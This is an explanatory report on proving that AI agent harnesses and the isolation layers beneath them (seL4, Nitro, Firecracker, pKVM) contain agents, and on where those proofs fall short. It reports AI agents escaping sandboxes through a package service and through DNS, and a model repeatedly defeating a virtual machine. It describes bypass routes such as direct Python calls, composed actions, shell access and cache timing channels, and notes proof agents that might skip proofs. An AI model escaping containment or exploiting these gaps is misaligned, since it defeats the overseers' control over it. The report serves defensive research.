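A proof that a system follows its policy doesn't detect omissions in the policy. Agenra's first policy for the report task required that an email's contents be classified as public, but not that they come from the cleaning tool, which removes private fields. During the trials, the agents proposed five emails with public text from another source. When the researchers replayed those calls, the proved core approved them all, while the hand-written guard refused them. A new rule partly closed the gap, but an attacker's text would still pass if the agent first ran it through the cleaning tool.

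Solvers can help people notice omissions. According to SoS-VO's *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, Access Analyzer works out what a policy allows, and customers then identify which of those permissions they intended. People generally find it easier to spot a mistake in a short list than to write a complete specification. A language model can also write the formal rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail rules from English, and the translation scored exactly the same as their own version when used with Qwen3-8B, though it contained some extra checks. Somebody still has to read the translation, because Agent-C would enforce it even if a rule were missing.

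Correct rules can still permit a harmful action if the data they rely on is wrong. Agenra can require that a report go only to the address in the company directory, but if an intruder has replaced that address with their own, the monitor will approve sending the report there. Missing data can be just as harmful. If a Cedar "forbid" rule depends on an attribute of a user whose record was never loaded, the engine hits an error and skips the rule. Validating the policy in advance does not prevent this. An engineer can test for it by removing one record at a time and checking that the engine allows no request it previously denied.

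All of these proofs also assume that the agent's actions reach the check. Agenra keeps the agent away from the policy and approvals by controlling which Python objects the agent's code receives, but Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not contain arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in the same process may be able to call a tool directly, without the request reaching the Lean core. Ruling that out requires a proof about the harness or a sandbox around the agent's code.

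## Proving the code that carries out an agent's actions

To rule out actions that bypass the policy check, an engineer has to prove properties of the harness itself. Moon and Varshney (2026) did this in *Containment Verification* for PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. As far as they know, theirs is the first such proof for any agent framework. They also claim that the guarantee holds however capable the model is.

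### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave, so Moon and Varshney assume almost nothing about it. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes conditions beside the code, and Dafny accepts the program only if a solver can show that the conditions always hold. In the Dafny version of PocketFlow's main loop, the call to the model is a procedure with no body. Its declaration specifies the type of value it returns but not how that value is produced, so the proof has to work for every value of that type, an approach verification researchers call "havoc".

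The loop receives a structured action, such as "read the file at this path" or "call this tool". PocketFlow's interface has four types of action, and a parser that the proof does not cover converts the model's text into one of them.

When the loop handles an action, it produces a boundary event, which represents an effect outside the program, such as reading a file. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy restricts events, so the model may request anything, and the proof covers only how the harness responds. PocketFlow's policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

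### Refinement between two state machines

The real loop contains details that have little to do with safety, such as its history and its early exits. Moon and Varshney therefore describe the system with two state machines, an abstract one that sets out the boundary rules and a concrete one that follows the loop's actual steps. They prove that the concrete machine refines the abstract one, which means the abstract machine can match everything the concrete machine does.

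In each step, a machine in state s receives action a, produces event e and moves to state s′. A safety condition Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if that step is acceptable. The abstract machine has its own version, Π_A, and the concrete machine has Π_C. Refinement requires the following:

- The two starting states correspond.
- Whenever the states correspond and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step for the same action, with a corresponding event, that leaves the two machines in corresponding states again.
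- If the abstract step satisfies Π_A, the matching concrete step satisfies Π_C.

By the soundness theorem, if refinement holds and every step of the abstract machine satisfies Π_A for every possible sequence of actions, then every step of the concrete machine satisfies Π_C, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the concrete machine, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The two machines start in corresponding states. When the concrete machine handles a₀, the abstract machine can take a matching step, after which the states still correspond. The same is true for a₁ and every later action, so the abstract machine has a run with exactly the same actions. Every step of that run is safe because the abstract machine is safe for all sequences of actions, so every matching concrete step is safe too. The argument holds regardless of where the actions came from.

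Suppose the chosen folder is /work/project and the model outputs a request to read /work/project/notes.txt. The concrete loop compares the path with the folder, produces a read event and adds the path to its record of reads. The abstract machine's rules allow reads inside the folder, so it can take the same step and add the same path to its own record. Every path in both records is inside the folder, so the step is safe.

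If the model outputs a request for /home/user/passwords.txt instead, the comparison fails. The loop produces an event with no effect and adds nothing to its record, and the abstract machine can do the same. If the programmer had left out the comparison, the loop would produce a read event for the password file. The abstract machine would have no matching step, so Dafny would reject the proof.

The proof guarantees only the rule as written. The published theorem for PocketFlow requires only that each recorded path begin, as text, with the folder's path, so it would hold even if the harness never resolved a path such as /work/project/../secrets to its real location.

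### What the PocketFlow proof covers

AI models wrote much of the specification and proof. In an automated pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal parts. When Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline revised it and tried again. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times in all, on two agents built with PocketFlow, one that reads files and one that answers questions from a set of documents.

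Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent's loop. Each run of the pipeline used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, close to the 2.5 million that Marchand and colleagues allowed the older models for each escape attempt.

Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the Python with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. They needed this test because the proof does not cover Dafny's translator. The guarantee applies to the generated Python, so a developer who installs the ordinary PocketFlow does not get it.

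The trusted base includes the policy, the definitions of which states and events correspond, Dafny, and the small pieces of code that connect the loop to the model, but not the model itself. The proof does not cover concurrency, timing or hardware faults.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the harness is useful, since a loop that refused every action would satisfy all three of PocketFlow's rules. PocketFlow is tiny, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the method has not yet been shown to work on frameworks such as LangChain, which have dozens of action types and more complicated loops.

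### Whether a more capable model could get round the proof

A stronger model may escape from a sandbox that held its predecessors. But it can still choose only from the same values of the action type, and the proof covers all of them. Moon and Varshney are right about this, and no number of escape trials could give the same assurance.

The guarantee holds for a deployed agent only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears as a boundary event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. It fails if the agent's code can call Python functions directly, or if the agent can exploit a bug in Python or the operating system. They therefore recommend running the verified harness inside a sandbox.

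The theorem holds however capable the model is, but a stronger model is more likely to find a route that the engineers forgot. Moon and Varshney argue that the match between the specification and the deployed system depends on engineering effort rather than on the AI's capability. Engineering effort does determine how many gaps there are, but whether an agent finds one before the engineers do also depends on how capable the agent is.

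The interface can also be so broad that the proof guarantees almost nothing. If the approved tools include a general command shell, every shell command satisfies the policy, even one that prints the password file, and Dafny would still accept the proof. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", so that the agent's only limits are the shell's own. This seriously limits the proof's usefulness for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which routinely run shell commands.

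Replacing the shell with narrower actions helps only if the actions remain narrow when combined. For example, an agent that can write a test file and run the tests can run arbitrary commands, as it could with a shell. The list of action types does not reveal such combinations.

The same problem arises with services. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach only a package service, but agents escaped in July by exploiting flaws in it. If a verified harness had let the agents send any request to the service, it would have permitted every request they used to escape, and the proof would have remained valid throughout. An action that accepted only a package's name and version would probably have left them far fewer ways to attack the service.

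The method therefore suits agents with a few well-defined actions, such as a customer-service agent that can look up an order and issue a refund below a fixed amount. Even then, the proof would not show whether what the agent tells the customer is true, because the policy cannot refer to the meaning of the model's text. Moon and Varshney leave such questions to other methods.

### A safety property that restricted nothing

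A statement about every member of a group is vacuously true if the group is empty. For example, "Every recorded tool call is on the approved list" is true if the harness records no tool calls. Moon and Varshney found a vacuously true statement among their own results.

They had taken precautions against bad specifications. An AI model that sees the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, so the step that writes the safety property normally has no access to the code. They call this an information barrier. Each specification then has to pass three quality gates before the final proof:

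| Gate | What the pipeline does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Checks that the Dafny code is well formed | Success within 30 seconds |
| Vacuity | Empties the proof's steps and removes nearly all of its supporting invariant | Dafny rejects the damaged proof |
| Discrimination | Has a language model add a plausible mistake to the proof file | Dafny rejects the faulty version |

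The pipeline was also run without the barrier to measure the barrier's effect. The problem appeared with the agent that answers questions from documents. This agent was supposed to read only those on an approved list, but the template for safety properties had no field for documents, and the closest field was the record of tool calls.

With the barrier in place, the AI model recorded each document as a tool call. The resulting property had a misleading name, but it did restrict which documents the agent could read. Without the barrier, the AI model could distinguish documents from tool calls, so it left the record of tool calls empty. Because the record was empty, the rule that every recorded tool call must be approved was true in every state the system could reach, and no rule covered the documents.

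Both versions passed all three gates. The gates test whether Dafny rejects the proof when it is damaged. Dafny did reject it, because other parts of the proof still had real content, such as the requirement that the agent's history agree with its step counter. No gate tested the safety rules individually.

Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the record each safety rule restricts is non-empty in at least one reachable state. An engineer could also remove the approved-list check from the agent's code and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, it never showed that the documents were protected. This is mutation testing applied to a proof, and the engineer doesn't have to guess in advance how the specification might be wrong.

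### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet is especially relevant because Moon and Varshney followed its proof style and used the same verifier.

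The researchers found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although they spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. Every bug was at the edge of the proof:

| Location | Bugs | Example | A check for this kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | The server could mistake one client request for several commands | Test the linking code with unusual inputs |
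| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition just above it, so it was always true | Break the program and confirm that verification fails |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed | Submit a false statement and confirm that the tool rejects it |

The mistaken requests came from code that separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not mark the spaces and line breaks inside a client's text. An agent harness has a similar component, the parser that turns a model's text into actions. In Moon and Varshney's design, a parsing mistake could produce an action that the model's text did not specify, but the action would still have to pass the policy check. The code that carries out a permitted read runs after the check, so the check would not stop it from opening the wrong file, and the proof would not reveal the error.

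IronFleet had no bugs of the first type and the fewest unproved components. However, its specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. A user who read only that the system was "verified" could easily have assumed that the proof covered this protection.

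Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such omissions by disabling random parts of the code and rerunning the verifier. In three IronFleet functions, finding a version that lacked the protection and still passed took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. At 2.5 seconds per check, the slowest time for a PocketFlow path, 8,015 attempts would take less than six hours.

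The most alarming fault was in the build tool. If the prover had crashed in the background, the tool reported that any program was correct, even one that asserted something false. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

The study is also good evidence for proofs. In four widely used distributed systems without proofs, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because those systems were much larger and had many more features. But they convincingly explain the difference in protocol bugs. A proved component can violate its intended guarantee only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and a fault in the specification or verifier hides that mistake.

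In 2026, kirancodes found the same pattern in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had built and proved in the language Lean. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude attack a copy without telling it that the code was verified. In more than 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found that a damaged archive could crash lean-zip, because the part that reads archive files used the size stated in the file without checking it. Nobody had proved any theorems about that part.

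### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Containment verification is part of a wider programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, and that testing alone cannot supply them. Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

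Much of the dispute is about the physical world, such as whether anyone could prove that a DNA synthesiser will never produce anything harmful. Software is an easier case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing insecure programs with verified ones and keeping unauthorised applications off a data centre's computers. They expect "provably compliant cybersecurity" to be useful even if their more ambitious ideas fail. They also argue that developers could spread the work over many AI systems by reusing specifications and methods. A verified harness can be reused in this way, because the company doesn't have to repeat the proof when it changes its model.

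In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that verifying code is worthwhile but objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software for internal bugs, but this did not prove that the lander would reach the surface safely.

A harness is a system of symbols, so this objection is weaker against the PocketFlow proof than against a proof about a drone. But effect exclusivity is a claim about a real computer. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact, provided it allows for everything that could really happen. Havoc is an extreme example, since it allows for every action the AI could request. The PocketFlow proof includes no equally cautious assumption about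 the rest of the computer.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the system they are using is the one described in the proof. Someone who uses an AI product over the internet can't inspect the system that runs it. Ammann answers that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, though users would also have to trust the hardware. The problem is smaller for a company that runs its own agents, because it can compile the verified source code itself.

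Dickson's strongest point for software boundaries is that AI is likely to help more with proving than with modelling and specification. Moon and Varshney's experiment supports this, because the AI model produced a proof that Dafny accepted, but the property it proved was vacuous. Ammann expects AI to help with specifications too, for example by finding surprising consequences of a draft, while people still read and approve the result.

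In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, supports the part of the programme that uses AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the larger programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration project.

Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, responded to the talk in the same discussion by proposing a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. It would let an output through only if the AI also supplied a proof that the output met the specification. Such a proof may be hard to find, but checking it takes little computation. Omohundro argues that proofs about the software are enough if an attacker can act only through the intended digital channels.

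PocketFlow is a small working example of a gatekeeper, although Moon and Varshney prove the gate correct once instead of requiring a new proof for every action. PocketFlow does not settle the argument about DNA synthesisers or drones. On software, the two sides mostly agree that verified code is worth having but disagree about how much it contributes to AI safety. The 2026 escapes suggest that it contributes a good deal, because the agents at OpenAI escaped by exploiting ordinary software flaws.

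### AI-written proofs

Until recently, the amount of work a proof required was a good reason not to verify a harness. The engineers who verified the operating-system kernel seL4 spent about ten times as long on the proof as on design and implementation, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). AI models have since greatly reduced the work that proofs require.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Claude Code on Iris, a system for proving facts about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries. It had no expert help and up to 30 attempts at each lemma. Earlier automated systems had proved roughly 12% to 48% of their targets, mostly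 on easier material.

Iris is public and experts had already proved its lemmas, so the model may have seen some of the proofs during training. A compiler proof from February is better evidence that AI can write new proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a proof that Paraskevopoulou had tried to write by hand and set aside. Claude Code produced about 7,800 lines of proof in around 96 hours, while experts had needed several months for a similar proof of 5,300 lines. Claude Code used the experts' proof as a template, and Paraskevopoulou guided it in plain language but wrote none of the proof.

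Small proofs are now cheap enough for ordinary projects. ImperialViolet reports that several models could prove four detailed properties of a function in a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change the function to make the proof easier, and the same approach may work less well on large systems. Larger projects are under way, though. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library, and one of its engineers said "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," according to slides from Lean (2026).

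An AI that writes proofs needs limits of its own. Proof assistants, the programs that check proofs, have a command that accepts a statement without a proof so that people can prove it later. Instead of proving a statement, an agent could use that command, add the statement as an assumption, or delete it from the file. Kan and colleagues' harness blocks these shortcuts and then has the proof assistant check the result. This way, nobody has to trust the agent, because the proof assistant rejects any incorrect proof. A fault like the one in IronFleet's build tool would remove that protection. An agent that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to trigger such a fault than a person who writes a few proofs a week.

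Writing the specification remains the difficult part. *FM-Agent* (2026) points out that AI proof tools still generally need a formal specification to start from, and that people find specifications harder to write when AI has also written the code, because they understand the code less well. PocketFlow's specification is manageable because the final theorem states all three safety rules in about a dozen lines. Listing every effect that a real coding agent could have on its computer would take much longer, and Dafny cannot check whether the list is complete.

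## Proving the isolation layer beneath the agent

An agent that runs its own programs can try to bypass even a verified harness, so the guarantee depends on the layer underneath. That layer includes the operating system's kernel and, for a virtual machine, the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. Engineers have proved all or part of some kernels and hypervisors correct, but they have mostly left out the code that handles devices such as disks and network cards, where an agent in a virtual machine would look for a way out.

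### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, for almost everything it does outside its own memory, such as opening a file or sending data. In a July 2026 talk summarised by the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj compared the main ways to keep an agent from misusing these calls.

The simplest option is to run the agent's commands as ordinary processes. This is fast, but each process calls the host's kernel directly, and a flaw there could give the agent control of the machine. A container hides other processes, files and networks from the agent and limits its share of the processor and memory. A filter called seccomp can also block chosen system calls. But the container still shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in any call the filter allows may let the agent out.

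gVisor, a tool developed at Google, handles many system calls itself before they reach the host's kernel. An attacker may then need one flaw in gVisor and another in the kernel. A microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, gives the agent a kernel of its own. An agent that takes over that kernel doesn't automatically control the host, because the processor's virtualisation hardware separates the two.

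| Isolation | What the agent can attack directly | What the engineer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The host's kernel | The kernel and its access settings |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel and the container's configuration |
| Container with a filter | The system calls that the filter allows | The filter and the kernel code behind those calls |
| gVisor | gVisor | gVisor, backed up by the part of the kernel it uses |
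| MicroVM | The hypervisor's interface and the emulated devices | The hypervisor, the device software and the processor |

Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, though any one machine runs only some of them. The proofs of the seL4 kernel cover about 10,000 lines, and the hypervisor in Android phones has about 11,000. A microVM's isolation can still depend on Linux. Firecracker, Amazon's program for running microVMs, uses a hypervisor built into the host's Linux kernel. The agent can reach much less of that kernel than it could from a container, but a flaw in the exposed part could still let the agent out.

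Bhardwaj preferred microVMs to both containers and gVisor, while acknowledging that they make escape harder rather than impossible.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

seL4's developers finished their first main proof in 2009. It establishes functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. This rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a buffer. For some configurations, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so the engineer no longer has to trust the compiler.

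A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allowed one program to read another's memory. The developers therefore also proved that the specification ensures integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot learn another program's information without authorisation. Because the code matches the specification, it has these properties too.

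Slides from the Australian research centre NICTA (2013) describe the first confidentiality theorem, which covered 8,830 lines of C. The developers have since extended the result to other processors, including 64-bit Arm, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

The developers report that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the proved code. They have found small defects in every kind of unproved code, including the boot code, and in configurations that the proofs don't cover. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in verified distributed systems.

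Two of the unproved configurations matter for agents. One lets the kernel run on several processor cores at once, and the other uses Intel's virtualisation hardware. Most agents need Linux, so a company that wanted to run them on top of seL4 would probably run Linux in virtual machines. On an ordinary multicore Intel server, it would be using both of the configurations in which the developers have found defects.

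### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real computer:

- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code must be correct. Reviewers check these by hand. Together they add about 1,500 lines to the 10,000 that the proofs cover.
- The hardware must work as the model predicts. This includes the caches and the unit that translates memory addresses.
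- The developers must have identified every condition under which the kernel's own use of virtual memory is safe. The proof assistant checks the conditions on their list but cannot tell whether the list is complete.
- No device may write to memory it shouldn't touch. Many network cards and disk controllers read and write memory directly, without the processor checking each access, so a faulty driver could make a card overwrite the kernel.

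An engineer can deal with the last problem by removing such devices or proving their drivers correct. The 2013 confidentiality theorem applied only if direct memory access was off and the kernel did not deliver signals from devices to programs, conditions that few useful servers could meet.

The theorems also depend on how the system is configured. If the configuration gives an agent's program write access to the memory of the program that logs its actions, the kernel will correctly allow the agent to alter the log. To reduce such mistakes, seL4 has a language for describing which programs can access what. In some configurations, a formally verified program sets up the machine at startup to match that description.

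To prove a harness correct on seL4, an engineer would also need to know exactly what each system call does for the program that makes it. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has yet proved that the kernel's specification has all the behaviour its reference manual describes. Calls that wait for another program are particularly difficult, because any number of unrelated events can happen before they return. Sison's group at UNSW Sydney has nearly finished these proofs for a few cases.

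Newer tools may make verified kernels less work to build. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote a microkernel called Atmosphere in about 6,000 lines of executable Rust and proved its functional correctness with Verus, a verifier that automates much of the reasoning.

### Timing channels

Suppose program T holds a secret, and program S runs in another sandbox on the same processor. The kernel gives them separate memory, but they take turns using the same caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. When T runs, it pushes some of S's data out of the cache. S can then time its own reads and learn from the slow ones which parts of the cache T used. T can also use this deliberately to send S a message. Both programs have obeyed every access rule, because neither touched the other's memory.

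seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't exclude this because its model of the hardware leaves out timing. A read returns the same value whether it is fast or slow, so the two cases look identical in the model.

Sison describes a remedy called time protection, which Ge and colleagues developed and tested for seL4. The kernel gives each program its own part of a cache where it can, and clears any shared state before switching programs. It also waits until a fixed time to start the next program, because how long the switch takes could reveal what the last program did.

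The tests showed that this can work only if the processor provides the necessary commands. The Intel-type and Arm processors that Ge tested had no way to clear much of the state inside each core, and the kernel could not always switch off the features involved, so software could not close some channels.

Researchers at UNSW and ETH Zürich now have an experimental processor with the missing features. One command clears the state inside a core, then waits until a set time. The processor's largest cache can also be split into parts of different sizes, which the kernel can clear separately. When Sison presented the work in July 2026, the proof that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware was still in progress.

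Most companies can't choose a processor on this basis, but they can run agents that must not communicate on separate physical machines, and keep any secret an agent must not learn off that agent's machine.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS often runs different customers' virtual machines on the same computer. Its Nitro hypervisor isolates these machines but also handles device drivers and business rules, which made it hard to prove correct. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers moved the isolation into a small separate program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which machines are created and when they run, but it can now access a customer's memory only through the engine, which checks every request.

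This design takes most of the hypervisor out of the trusted base for confidentiality and integrity. A bug in the scheduler might still stop a customer's machine from running, but it should not expose the machine's memory.

Confidentiality limits how information flows, so the engineers compared pairs of states that look the same to an observer but contain different private numbers. If a program sets a public number to 1 whenever the private number is 1, the public numbers may then differ between the two states and reveal the private ones. The proof shows that no verified operation lets the observer tell two such states apart, except through information the policy allows the observer to see.

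The first descriptions of the proof were broader than later ones. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and wrote that the engine behaved as specified "for all operations". In 2026 Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported 330,000 lines, but with a narrower scope. The proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines, their power controls, and some of the handling of memory faults. They do not yet cover the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to the virtual machine.

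The engine is in commercial use on all of AWS's Graviton5 machines. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that testing covers the parts not yet verified, and that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would let them check that the theorems are as strong as their descriptions.

On AWS, the engine separates one rented machine from another. If a company puts ten agents in containers on one of these machines, the agents still share its Linux kernel. The engine also doesn't control which websites the machine may contact.

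### Bounded proofs for Firecracker

Firecracker runs microVMs for two of Amazon's cloud services and handles trillions of requests a month, according to *Firecracker*, the paper that introduced it. Firecracker's engineers used a tool called Kani to prove selected properties of selected components.

Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, demonstrate the tool on a function from Firecracker's rate limiter, which stops one virtual machine from using more than its share of disk and network capacity. The function finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division. A unit test would try a few pairs, whereas Kani treats both numbers as unknown, writes out the division loop a fixed number of times, and uses a solver to check whether any pair violates the stated conditions. For 64-bit numbers the loop runs at most 93 times, so a limit of 94 covers every case. If the engineer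 sets the limit too low, Kani reports that the result is inconclusive.

In this case the solver had not finished after an hour. Delmas and colleagues therefore gave Kani the loop invariant that each round leaves the set of common divisors unchanged. They also stated that one of the numbers shrinks each round, so the loop must end. Kani could then check a single general round instead of 94 particular ones, and all 202 checks passed in 0.54 seconds.

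The theorem they proved states only that the function's result is greater than zero. The invariant implies that the result also divides both numbers, but the solver could not complete that step. An engineer can also make a proof vacuous by giving Kani an impossible assumption about the inputs, so Delmas and colleagues advise reviewing the assumptions as carefully as the code.

By August 2023 Firecracker had 27 of these proofs, which took about 15 minutes in total to run, according to the Kani project's blog (2023). They run again whenever somebody changes the code. They cover parts of the rate limiter and of VirtIO, the interface through which a virtual machine uses its emulated disks and network cards. AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* reports that the work exposed five bugs in the rate limiter. The worst was a rounding error that let a machine exceed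 its limit by up to 0.01%. In VirtIO, the engineers found that a check for overlapping memory regions was missing, which could have let an untrusted virtual machine crash Firecracker at startup.

The VirtIO proofs are probably more valuable for containing an agent, because they cover part of the boundary that an agent could attack directly. But most of Firecracker has only been tested, and Anthropic's list of flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview includes some in Firecracker.

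### Testing Android's pKVM against a specification

On Android phones, Google's pKVM hypervisor protects the main kernel and sensitive virtual machines from each other. Its developers wrote it in C and assembly and did not design it for formal proof. In *Ghost in the Android Shell* (2025), Memarian, Simner and colleagues looked for a way to check it that takes less work than a proof.

They wrote a second program, also in C, that calculates what pKVM should do. Suppose the Android kernel asks to share a page of memory with pKVM. The check then works as follows:

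1. The test software records who owns the relevant memory.
2. pKVM handles the request, and the test software records the memory again.
3. The specification calculates the correct result from the first record. If the page belonged only to Android, pKVM should gain access to it while Android remains the owner. Otherwise, pKVM should refuse and leave the memory as it was.
4. The test software compares this result with the second record. Any difference means that either pKVM or the specification is wrong.

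Cedar's developers use a similar method, but a hypervisor like pKVM is harder to test. Several processor cores can run pKVM's code at once, so the test software can record a piece of memory only while pKVM holds the lock that stops other cores from changing it. Random requests also tend to crash the kernel that runs the tests. Memarian and colleagues wrote a request generator that avoids most of these crashes, and ran it for up to 24 hours at about 200,000 requests an hour. They also wrote 41 tests by hand, more than half of them for errors.

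The work exposed five bugs in pKVM, including two missing checks and two faults in how it handles simultaneous events. The researchers found four of the five while reading the code closely enough to write the specification, and only one by running it. The random tests were more useful for correcting the specification, where they exposed nine errors.

The project took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 for pKVM. It doesn't provide a proof, and the specification leaves out devices, the interrupt controller, timing channels and a few operations that release a lock partway through. The checks slowed the handwritten tests by a factor of 11.5, so they are meant for development and not for phones in use.

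pKVM also has a security certificate at SESIP Level 5, awarded after testing by the laboratory Dekra, according to Slashdot's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve SESIP Level 5*. That is another form of evidence from testing and review, and it doesn't turn the tests into a proof.

### How far the evidence reaches

| System | Proved | Tested | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
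| seL4 | Code matches specification; integrity and confidentiality in some configurations | Cache handling and unproved configurations | Hardware faults and devices that overwrite memory |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Isolation during the main operations on virtual machines | Parts not yet proved, such as device management | Errors in the Rust compiler or hardware |
| Firecracker | Selected properties of the rate limiter and VirtIO | The rest of Firecracker | The host's Linux kernel |
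| pKVM | Nothing in this project | Most requests, against the specification | Devices, interrupt controller and timing channels |

An agent in an ordinary container depends on the Linux kernel, which nobody has proved correct as a whole. In 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw that had been in the kernel for nearly a decade and could give a program privileges it should not have. seL4's proved code had no known defects over a longer period. The comparison favors seL4, though, because it does far less than Linux and fewer people attack it.

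### Whether sandboxing is enough

After the escapes of 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) to weigh the competing arguments about how far isolation can be relied on.

Those who favour better isolation can point out that the failures were fairly ordinary. The OpenAI agents got out through a package service rather than by breaking a microVM's isolation. Green notes that OpenAI first rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had not needed the service, because a read-only copy of the packages would have been enough. Keirstead added that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a device that physically limits data to travelling in one direction.

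Isolation also doesn't depend on the model's intentions. *Guillotine* (2025), which proposes a hypervisor for hostile AI systems, cites research showing that if training leaves any chance of an undesirable behaviour, some prompt can bring it out. It concludes that developers must supplement alignment training with sandboxing.

The case against rests partly on the quality of real sandboxes. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an experiment from the blog of the security company Trail of Bits, in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly defeated a virtual machine. The experimenter concluded that standard virtual machines have "simply too much attack surface", and that even giving one a display adds to it. This is strong evidence against using a standard virtual machine. It is weaker evidence against a microVM with very few devices or a hypervisor with a formally verified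 core, though the proofs mostly don't cover device handling, and the experiment shows why that matters.

Better isolation does not reduce the harm an agent can do with access it is supposed to have. The industry group CoSAI describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. Even a perfect hypervisor would let the agent tamper with a stranger's booking, because the request would go to a permitted address. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular user, action, resource and set of conditions. An agent that delegates work should pass on less authority than it has, or at most the same amount.

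OpenAI's package service falls between these two kinds of failure. The agents had permission to use it, but they had to exploit a flaw in it to reach the internet. A stronger virtual machine would not have stopped them. Green mentions a later case, in September, when an OpenAI agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. Many sandboxes allow DNS lookups because ordinary software needs them, so engineers have to treat the lookup service as another possible way out.

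Permitted access is also growing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine. Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and wider access increases the potential damage even if the sandbox works perfectly.

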